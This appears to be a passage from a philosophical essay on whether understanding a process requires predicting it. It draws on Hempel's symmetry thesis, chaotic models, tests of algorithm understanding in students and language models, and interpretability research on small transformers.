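Hempel's demand that an explanation make the event highly probable is harder to accept. Suppose an atom has a 10 per cent chance of decaying within a day. On Hempel's view, physicists can explain why such an atom survives the day but not why it decays, although they know the same things about it in both cases. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon later objected on these grounds. If they are right, some events can be explained as well as possible even though nobody could have predicted them.

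Scriven's other counterexample was evolution, which he thought biologists could explain but not predict. For example, a biologist can explain why the animals that could swim survived when an island flooded, even if she had no way to foresee the flood. Hempel replied by separating the story of evolution, which records what lived when, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. He thought the story mostly describes what happened rather than explaining it. To explain a particular survival or extinction fully, biologists would have to add enough conditions to the theory for the outcome to follow, and those conditions would also have been enough to predict it.

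This reply is consistent, but it means that very few explanations in biology or medicine count as full. It also makes the thesis a less useful test of understanding, since biologists clearly understand a good deal about why swimming helped.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

Philosophers have since proposed weaker conditions for understanding. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) propose that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. The idea came from physicists. Richard Feynman told his students that Paul Dirac claimed to understand an equation when he could work out what its solutions would be like without solving it, and Werner Heisenberg had written something similar about theories.

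A heated gas in a sealed container is a good example. Heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who can picture this knows which way the pressure will change before calculating how much.

De Regt and Dieks stress that a theory's intelligibility depends on context, including the skills of the people using it. The same would apply to a program, which one reader may find clear and another baffling. A system that reads its own program may also find it clear or baffling, even if its self-description is complete.

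In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the American philosopher James Woodward proposes a different condition, that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He means differences made by *interventions*, which change one thing directly and affect others only through it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but if someone holds the needle still, the storm comes anyway, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Syphilis does help to explain paresis by this standard, even though the doctor could not have predicted the man's illness, because treating the syphilis early would have prevented the paresis.

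### A population that nobody can forecast

Someone can meet both conditions for a system and still be unable to forecast it exactly. Take a simple model of an insect population, where *x* is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Next year's population is

4*x*(1 − *x*)

A population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, then 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. If it starts at 0.300001, the numbers stay almost the same for the first ten years, but in the twentieth year the first population is at 0.94 and the second at 0.03. The rule is chaotic, and small differences roughly double each year on average, so counting the insects a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten years.

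The rule is easy to understand. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than a quarter, so the population never exceeds 1. When the population gets close to 1, it crashes the following year because 1 − *x* is close to 0. After a crash, it nearly quadruples every year until it is no longer small. Anyone who can see this from the formula meets de Regt and Dieks's condition.

They can also answer Woodward's questions. Starting at 0.7 instead of 0.3 would make no difference after the first year, because 0.7 × 0.3 is the same as 0.3 × 0.7. If insects bred half as fast, so that the 4 in the formula were a 2, any population that started between 0 and 1 would settle at 0.5. This is because the new rule squares 1 − 2*x* every year, and 1 − 2*x* is zero when *x* is 0.5. From a start of 0.3, 1 − 2*x* goes from 0.4 to 0.16 to 0.0256 and quickly approaches zero.

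A defender of premise 1 could object that the forecaster's understanding of the rule would let her predict year 20 if she had the missing information about the starting population. That is correct, but it means she understands the rule without being able to make the forecast. With the factoring program, she knows the input exactly and lacks only the time to finish the calculation. If a lack of data doesn't show a lack of understanding, it would be strange if a lack of time did.

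### The case for prediction

Prediction is still relevant to understanding. Douglas argues that when philosophers gave up the symmetry thesis, they went too far and began to discuss explanation as if it had nothing to do with prediction. In her view, a scientific explanation is a tool for making new, testable predictions, which don't have to include the event it explains.

Her example of a failure is Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. The story gives a cause, but nobody can use it to work out which other animals should have spots. Evolutionary theory does much better, despite what Scriven said. Biologists can use it to predict which fossils will be found in rocks of a certain age (no humans alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for example) and how similar the genes of two species will be.

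A similar disagreement arose over computer models of societies. Joshua Epstein argued in 2008 that prediction should play only a minor role in judging an explanation, and pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when and where the next one will strike. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that this goes against centuries of scientific practice. The earthquake example fits Douglas's view well, because plate tectonics leads geologists to expect most earthquakes near the edges of plates.

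Douglas has another reason to insist on prediction. She cites J. D. Trout, who argues that a feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight, as when people learn how something happened and think they could have predicted it. Making predictions helps catch this mistake. Suppose someone says that the factoring program picks whichever number suits it best. That explanation fits an output of 83, but it would fit 97 or 12 equally well. Someone who could say nothing more specific would not understand the program, even if they felt they did.

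But Douglas's condition doesn't require anyone to foresee the output. She defines prediction by what the predictor knows, so a prediction can be about something that has already happened. Someone who sees 83 appear on the screen and then says that the log will show 82 divisions has made a prediction in her sense. This is good evidence that they understand the program, and they could not have given it if the program were a black box to them.

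Her history of the debate is a little one-sided. She notes that when Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph attributing explanation's importance to its "potential predictive force". She takes this as a sign that the link between explanation and prediction was weakening. But his long new essay in the same book, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, begins with the human need to foresee and control changes, which he calls one of the two main motives for science.

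De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, ties understanding to prediction more closely than Douglas does. For him, understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. Under the condition he proposed with Dieks, it should be enough to predict that the pressure will rise, without predicting by how much.

### Which predictions matter

"Prediction" can therefore mean several things, and a person may be able to make one kind and not another:

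| What someone might predict | Factoring program, given 8051 | Insect population | Paresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output | 83 | Its size in year 20 | Which untreated patients will develop it |
| Kind of output | A prime no larger than 89 | Never above 1, with a crash after every peak near 1 | Some untreated patients, and nobody without syphilis |
| Response to change | 97, if the search starts at 90 | It settles at 0.5 if the insects breed half as fast | Early treatment prevents it |

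Premise 1 fails if it requires predicting the exact output. It is more plausible if it requires predicting only the kind of output, but people can understand a procedure quite well and still be unable to say something basic about its results. For example, Lothar Collatz is known for a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this takes eight steps. Mathematicians have been able to follow every step for decades, but they have not proved that the procedure always stops.

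They could still answer some questions about changes. For example, doubling the starting number always adds exactly one step, because the procedure first halves it again. They seem to have understood how the procedure gets from each number to the next, but not why it reaches 1 from every starting number anyone has tried, so their inability to predict matched a gap in their understanding.

So a better version of premise 1 would apply to particular features of an algorithm's behaviour. Anyone who understands why its outputs have a certain feature should be able to say, without running it, how some changes would affect that feature. The programmer knows that the factoring program returns primes because it tries small numbers first. If it counted down from just below its input, it would return the largest factor instead, and she can see that this need not be prime. (For 8052, it would be 4026.)

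The words "without running it" are needed because a clerk who reruns a modified program can report the effect of any change, provided the run ends, but may have no idea why the change had that effect. The ability is limited to "some changes" because the effects of others can be as hard to predict as the original outcome. For example, predicting where the insect population would be in year 20 if it had started at 0.300002 is as hard as making the original forecast.

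This version of premise 1 seems right, but it no longer supports the conclusion that capable systems cannot understand themselves. To reach that conclusion, premise 2 would have to mean that a capable system cannot work out the effects of such changes on its own program, which neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem shows.

### Prediction without understanding

Someone who understands nothing about the process can also make exact predictions. In 1909 the American mathematician D. N. Lehmer published a table of the smallest factors of numbers up to about ten million, leaving out numbers divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. A reader who looks up 8051 can answer "83" long before the factoring program finishes, without knowing what a factor is. But the table doesn't show what the program would do if its search started at 90.

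Hempel himself doubted that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. His example was Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear shortly before a measles rash. A doctor can use them to predict the rash, but they don't explain why it occurs.

The case of a perfect predictor is less clear. De Regt and Dieks argue that an oracle whose predictions always came true would not be a scientific theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions arise. Salmon considered Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of the whole universe and can calculate everything that will happen. At first he thought people with the demon's powers would still want explanations, but he later wrote that the demon "would have no occasion to ask" why anything happens.

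Unlike a factor table, though, the demon predicts by applying the laws of nature to the state of the world, so it could also calculate what would have happened in a different state. A perfect oracle might be unable to do this.

Some scientific software makes excellent predictions but leaves its users wanting an explanation. Boge and colleagues discuss AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks but does not explain how proteins fold. They allow that the network may contain some image of the folding mechanism, but then somebody would have to explain the network.

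### Better forecasts of the brain

Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that models in parts of neuroscience have become better at prediction and worse at providing understanding. One of her examples is software that moves a cursor or a robotic arm based on activity in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement.

An early method, from 1986, assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The software draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a longer arrow for more firing, and adds the arrows together. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the arm will move down and slightly to the left. Some of the method's assumptions are false, such as that the preferred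 directions are evenly spread, but it worked well enough for researchers to use it for nearly three decades.

Newer software uses neural networks that learn the relationship between brain activity and movement from recordings. In one comparison, a network moved the cursor faster and more accurately than the best older method, and handled day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses better. But its builders cannot describe, even roughly, how a neuron's firing relates to the movement the network predicts.

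Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision. Simple models that add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view predict its responses to dots and bars well, but its responses to photographs and films badly. Neural networks do much better. One network, trained on recordings of retinal cells responding to random flicker, predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

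She thinks this trade-off will remain even after networks become easier to analyse. The networks predict well because they closely approximate a complicated calculation in the brain, and the older models are easy to understand because they leave out most of the complications. She limits the claim to models of what neurons compute.

The older models are partly wrong about the brain, which is a difficulty for Chirimuuta's view. A critic could say that researchers understood those models very well but understood the brain less well than they thought. Chirimuuta answers that understanding need not consist of true beliefs, and that a false but simple picture can still provide it. This is plausible when the picture is roughly right about what matters, as the sum of arrows seems to be, but less plausible when the picture only happens to fit the experiments people have done.

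Her test of understanding also involves prediction. She uses de Regt and Dieks's condition, which an older model meets because researchers can see roughly what it will do. The trade-off she describes is therefore between precise predictions from a calculation and rough ones that people can make for themselves.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap inside a neural network. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton explained those shapes by a force. The researchers asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force.

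The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using a few correct examples. If it had already been using Newton's law, those examples should have been enough.

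The network's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for formulas that fit the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

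A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not have learned the full force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two correct values of the force from each orbit in the test. Within an orbit, only the distance changes, so two values should be plenty for anyone who knows the law. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network did not apply the law to the new task, although it doesn't rule out that the network contained something like the law and the extra training failed to use it.

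In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without labels saying what the values were. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor, even though such models are trained on a great deal of text about gravity. The test doesn't show much about whether the models understood the law, because it used only five solar systems and didn't identify the values as forces.

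In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the network had learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. In their own simulations, they gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

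What a network encoded depended heavily on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The researchers tested this by trying to read each quantity off the network's internal activity with a simple formula. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it to make its predictions.

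The network given 100 positions made better forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. But an ellipse fitted to past positions can't be used to work out how long a year would last if the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth were just as far away. Newton's law gives an answer of about 258 days.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works. Their results support the claim that it isn't sufficient, since the network with the better forecasts of where the planet would go had the less precise representation of the force. They don't test whether prediction is necessary.

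## Tests for having understood an algorithm

One way to test whether someone understands a program is to ask how a change would affect it, without letting them run it. Researchers have tried several other tests on people, on language models and on their own explanations of how a network works. Algorithms suit such tests because the examiner can usually work out the right answers.

*Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) defines understanding an algorithm by what it enables someone to do. It describes levels of understanding and illustrates them with the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger number with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last nonzero remainder.

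| Level | What someone must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right output for easy inputs | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Give the steps as well | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Write instructions that work for every input | Write a function that finds the GCD |
| 4a. Exemplification | Find an input that makes the algorithm behave in a certain way | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? |
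| 4b. Explanation | Explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Explain it to a student who struggles with algebra |
| 5a. Extrapolation | Work out whether a change makes a difference | Does doubling the larger number always mean more divisions? |
| 5b. Counterfactual reasoning | Explain what difference a change makes, and why | Why do neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most steps? |

The answer to question 4a is 34. Dividing 55 by 34 leaves 21, dividing 34 by 21 leaves 13, and so on down the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Until the last step, each number goes into the next larger one only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible and the algorithm needs eight divisions. The answer to question 5a is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take only one.

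The lowest level of this scale requires only producing the exact output for inputs that are easy enough. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. The programmer who wrote the factoring program could do well on levels 4 and 5 without predicting the answer 83, so on this view premise 1 requires the wrong ability.

Level 5a is too demanding if taken literally, though, because it includes determining whether another algorithm gives the same output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no method can do this for all other algorithms, so an examiner has to choose changes that somebody can analyse.

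### Students and language models

Reid and Vempala asked about the Euclidean algorithm and the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes from one point to another. Ford–Fulkerson looks for a path with spare capacity, sends as much as it can along that path, and repeats until no such path is left. They analysed the answers of 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students, all of whom had said they understood the algorithm they were asked about.

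The students' average scores fell with each question, and the doctoral students beat the undergraduates on the last two. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same and better than GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall but did worse at level 5.

The models were better at writing code than at working through examples, and the reverse was true of the students. For the models, then, doing well at a higher level did not guarantee doing well at a lower one. A system can evidently reproduce a well-known procedure and still make mistakes when it follows one.

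One question required a network in which Ford–Fulkerson would use exactly six paths. An easy answer is to connect the start to the end through six separate intermediate points. Six of the nine students given this question answered that way, and the other three didn't try. None of the models' networks needed six paths. All three models also tried to refute a true statement about GCDs. In GPT-3.5's counterexample, both sides equaled 2, but it called them unequal.

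These models are all more than two years old and there were only 23 students, so the scores matter less than the kinds of question that separated the groups. Both algorithms are standard textbook material, and a model could pass level 4b by repeating an explanation from its training data. Reid and Vempala reply that many of their questions used random numbers, and that the students had presumably seen the material before too. Their reply is fair, but it is stronger for numerical questions than for those that ask for an explanation in words, because a network with six paths is harder to remember than a paragraph about Ford–Fulkerson.

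### Predicting a model from explanations of it

Machine-learning researchers often test understanding by measuring *simulatability*, which is how well someone given an explanation of a system can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students tried to predict the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

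Students first studied examples of a network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a counterfactual version of the test, they saw an input and the network's decision, and predicted what it would decide after a change to the input. The network had got half of the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

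Before seeing any explanations, the students were right about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference. LIME, which fits a simple formula to a network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. A method that compared each input with a similar stored case raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions by nearly 10 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them, which fits Trout's warning against trusting a feeling of understanding.

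Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, with 1,150 people online, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. The title replaces "create" with "predict" in a line that Richard Feynman left on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand". The researchers hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output. They tested six methods that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier.

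One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. By the last session, people who had seen highlights from the best method predicted its decisions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen only the pictures and decisions. On a task with leaves, the gain was smaller, from 79 to 86 per cent at best. With two species of fox that the classifier often confused, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because highlighting a fox's ear shows people that the classifier uses the ear, but not which feature of the ear matters.

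They also checked whether useful explanations were faithful ones. The usual measure of faithfulness is how far the classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. Some of the methods that scored best on this measure were among the least useful to people, so an explanation can match the classifier's process well without helping the person reading it.

Prediction was a reasonable test in the husky experiment. Someone who has worked out that the classifier relies on the background can predict what it would do with a wolf on a different background. Knowing about animals doesn't help, because half the examples were mistakes. The test depends on ruling out every other way of getting the answer, which has become harder since researchers began using language models in place of people.

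### Predictors that don't need the explanation

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the explanations to a language model and ask it to predict the classifier's answers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that these predictors can do well without the explanations. Half of the test cases were again mistakes by the classifier, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, language models scored above 70 per cent when the only information they were given about the classifier was its task and the names of its possible answers, so they must have made at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes themselves.

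Adding explanations changed little. In one case, a classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The predictor's average score was the same with both.

Poché and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_0", creates a different shortcut. The predictor then has to learn from the explanations what each label means, so an explanation can help just by revealing the hidden name. They wrote a deliberately useless explanation that did only this, in effect telling the predictor that Class_0 was "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation method they tried.

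The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. One of the four also behaved differently from the rest. Poché and colleagues add that small gains do not prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. But the basic difficulty, as with Lehmer's factor table, is that there can be easier ways to find the right answer than understanding.

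### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Another test is whether someone can describe a system's parts and how they work together. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Enthusiasts had used microscope photographs to trace the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and had written a simulator that reproduced the state of every one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

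Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording used this method on the chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but that doesn't make any of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, and only that game happened to need them while it was starting up.

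Other methods were similarly misleading. A few transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although none was directly related to brightness. Regions of the chip had their own rhythms, much as brain regions do, but these were by-products of the computation. Some analyses found real features, including the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but none led to the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in registers, and moves on to the next.

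Jonas and Kording deliberately used the methods without much thought about what the chip was for, and they tested only whether the games would start, so a patient investigator could have done better. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. Still, the study shows prediction without understanding unusually clearly. The simulator could predict every voltage in the chip, and the researchers, like the clerk who reruns a modified program, could find out exactly what would happen if any transistor were missing.

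They also discuss repair as a test. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that people understand a radio when they can fix a broken one. For a brain region or circuit, the equivalent would be describing its function accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. This test is demanding, and it comes close to Feynman's original standard of being able to create the thing.

### Understanding the recipe

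Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose a way round the problem in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines and teach them to students. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them all, nobody can use them to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that, for now, people best understand such a network through its architecture, its training objective and its learning rule.

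Lillicrap and Kording's argument rests on compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list would leave out a great deal that matters. Object recognition may be even harder to compress, because the world is full of unrelated facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle. Most of what a trained network contains came from data like this, so they doubt that anyone could write a short description of it that works.

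Knowing the training recipe gives people some control, since they can change the objective and have a good idea of how the finished network will differ. But the recipe only explains how the network was produced. Explaining why it called a particular cat a dog requires knowing what the network does now. A system that knew only how it had been trained would be like a person who knows which school they went to but can't say how they do long division.

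Lillicrap and Kording allow that a better description might be found. They suggest that a good test of one is whether people could use it to write a working network directly, without training. This is still far off for large networks, but researchers have found a description of the right kind for at least one very small network.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the correct answer is 37.

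Anyone who can add can predict this network's output almost perfectly. Simulatability is therefore useless as a test here, because passing it requires no knowledge of the network, not even whether it uses a table of all 12,769 pairs, carries digits as children do, or uses some other method.

Nanda and colleagues found that it turns numbers into angles. Imagine 113 evenly spaced marks around a circle. The number 100 is a turn through 100 marks, and 50 is a turn through another 50. Together they go once round the circle and end at mark 37. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring marks, it can combine the numbers *a* and *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:

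cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

These give the position of the sum without the network ever having added *a* and *b* in the ordinary way. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a third identity:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens only when *c* is the right remainder, so the right answer gets the highest score.

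With a single circle, the scores would be too close together. If the right answer is 37, then 36 and 38 score 0.998. The network avoids this by using several circles at once, on which the same number corresponds to turns of different sizes. Suppose a second circle turns 40 times as far for each number. On that circle, 36 and 38 score −0.61. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 1.91, so the gap is more than 50 times wider than with one circle.

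To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies, each corresponding to one of the circles, from the network's internal activity. The network's performance suffered only when they removed frequencies that their account relied on. This is the same kind of experiment as disabling transistors in the 6502, except that Nanda and colleagues could predict which removals would matter, and a wrong prediction would have counted against their account.

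The network first memorised its training examples and failed on everything else. Much later, it rather suddenly began to get new pairs right, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues used their account to measure the circles inside the network, and found that the new method had been building up gradually before the answers improved, which could not be seen from the answers alone.

Knowing how a network was trained doesn't seem to be enough to work out which algorithm it learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which changes to the training settings produced networks that used different mechanisms for the same sums. People learned which mechanism a network used by looking inside it.

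Finding a short description may also depend on having the right vocabulary. Networks can learn to multiply and take the remainder too, and at first their method looked much messier, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. For remainders after division by 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. Their product is therefore the sixth power, which is 1, the remainder of 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying numbers becomes adding their places in this list. Once the researchers arranged the numbers in such an order, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding on a circle again. Failing to find a short description at first therefore doesn't show that a network has none.

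### Short proofs

A convincing account of a mechanism can still leave a lot out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much such accounts leave out by using them to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

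The simplest proof of this is to try all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and no understanding. But the researchers had also worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer assigns *attention* to each part of its input, which determines how much that part affects the output. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give the next lower integer, and then copy the number that gets the most. The order of the four numbers makes almost no difference.

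A proof that uses some of these facts can skip most of the inputs. It takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95 per cent. Proofs that rely more heavily on the mechanism take around 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70 per cent.

The guarantee weakens because the account is incomplete, and the proof must cover the worst case for whatever the account leaves unexplained. If ten parts of a network can each be off by 1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total error of 10, even though independent errors would usually add up to about 3. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts tended to give better guarantees, and they regard these accumulating errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

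*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge any account of a mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. Both criteria matter because anyone with enough computing power can prove a great deal about a network by brute force, while a weak enough guarantee can be proved in one line.

### Averages without samples

An estimate can be less pessimistic than a proof, since it can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel out. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has been looking for ways to estimate a network's average output from its structure. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results.

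The factoring program shows the difference. Half of all whole numbers are even, so it returns 2 for half of its inputs. It returns 3 for a third of the rest, or one input in six, and 5 for one in fifteen, so its answer is 5 or less for about 73 per cent of inputs. Someone who instead tested the program on 100 random numbers would typically miss this figure by about 4 percentage points. They would probably not see the answer 83, which, by the same reasoning, comes up for roughly one input in 670.

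In 2025 Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured that some method based on structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this in a simple case, wide networks with random weights. The Center's researchers show, in theory and in experiments, that they can estimate these networks' average output with far less computation than sampling requires. They think the approach could be especially useful for rare events, which random samples tend to miss.

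These networks had not been trained, so they contained no learned algorithm to understand, and how well the approach will work on networks that do contain one is an open question. The test is still interesting because a person could pass it for the factoring program without being able to predict the answer for even one large number, and their knowledge would clearly come from how the program works.

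### The tests applied to one program

There is no agreement about which test to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, argues that the field needs a standard way to evaluate its claims and proposes one that scores them on five dimensions. A single score would probably hide too much, since each test wrongly passes some people and wrongly fails others.

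Being able to describe an algorithm briefly is a promising sign of understanding it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when networks go from memorising to generalising, their internal complexity usually falls, as if a few rules had replaced a long list of cases. But ordinary file-compression software can also shorten a program's text, and nobody thinks it understands the program.

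Here is how six of the tests would work for the factoring program:

| Test | Task | Who would wrongly pass | Who would wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Carry out the search for 8051 by hand | A clerk who follows the instructions without knowing what a factor is | The programmer, if she makes a slip in one of the 82 divisions |
| Predict | Give the answer before the search ends | Someone with Lehmer's factor table | The programmer, who has no quicker method to hand |
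| Answer counterfactual questions | Describe what would happen if the search counted down | Someone who reruns the changed program and reads out the result | The programmer, if the question is what a search from 90 would return, which takes another search |
| Repair or improve | Make the program faster | Someone who tries random edits until one works | A mathematician who knows why the method works but can't write code |
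| Prove properties | Prove that the answer for 8051 is a prime no larger than 89 | Someone who runs the program and checks that 83 is such a prime | Someone who sees why this must be so but can't write a proof |
| Compress | Describe the program briefly | Someone who has memorised "it finds the smallest factor above 1" and has no idea how | Someone who understands the program but can't shorten it, because it is only a few lines long already |

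A system that passes a test without understanding the algorithm has usually run the program or looked up the result. This is a particular problem when a system answers questions about itself, since it can always run its own code. An examiner can avoid the problem by asking about every input at once, for example whether skipping the even numbers after 2 could ever change the answer. It could not, and a system that had read the program could explain why in a sentence, but no number of runs would establish it.

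## How people explain and predict themselves

An examiner can work out the right answers to questions about the factoring program by reading it. Nobody can read a person's mind that way, so psychologists check people's accounts of themselves indirectly. Some change one detail of a situation, measure how much the change alters people's choices, and ask those people what influenced them. Others ask people what they will do and then see whether they do it. Both kinds of study have found large errors, but the errors have different causes, and people who explain themselves well don't necessarily predict themselves well.

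### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewers asked.

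In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

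Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they made it. For example, the weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If this is right, outsiders with the same ideas about what is plausible should give the same explanations.

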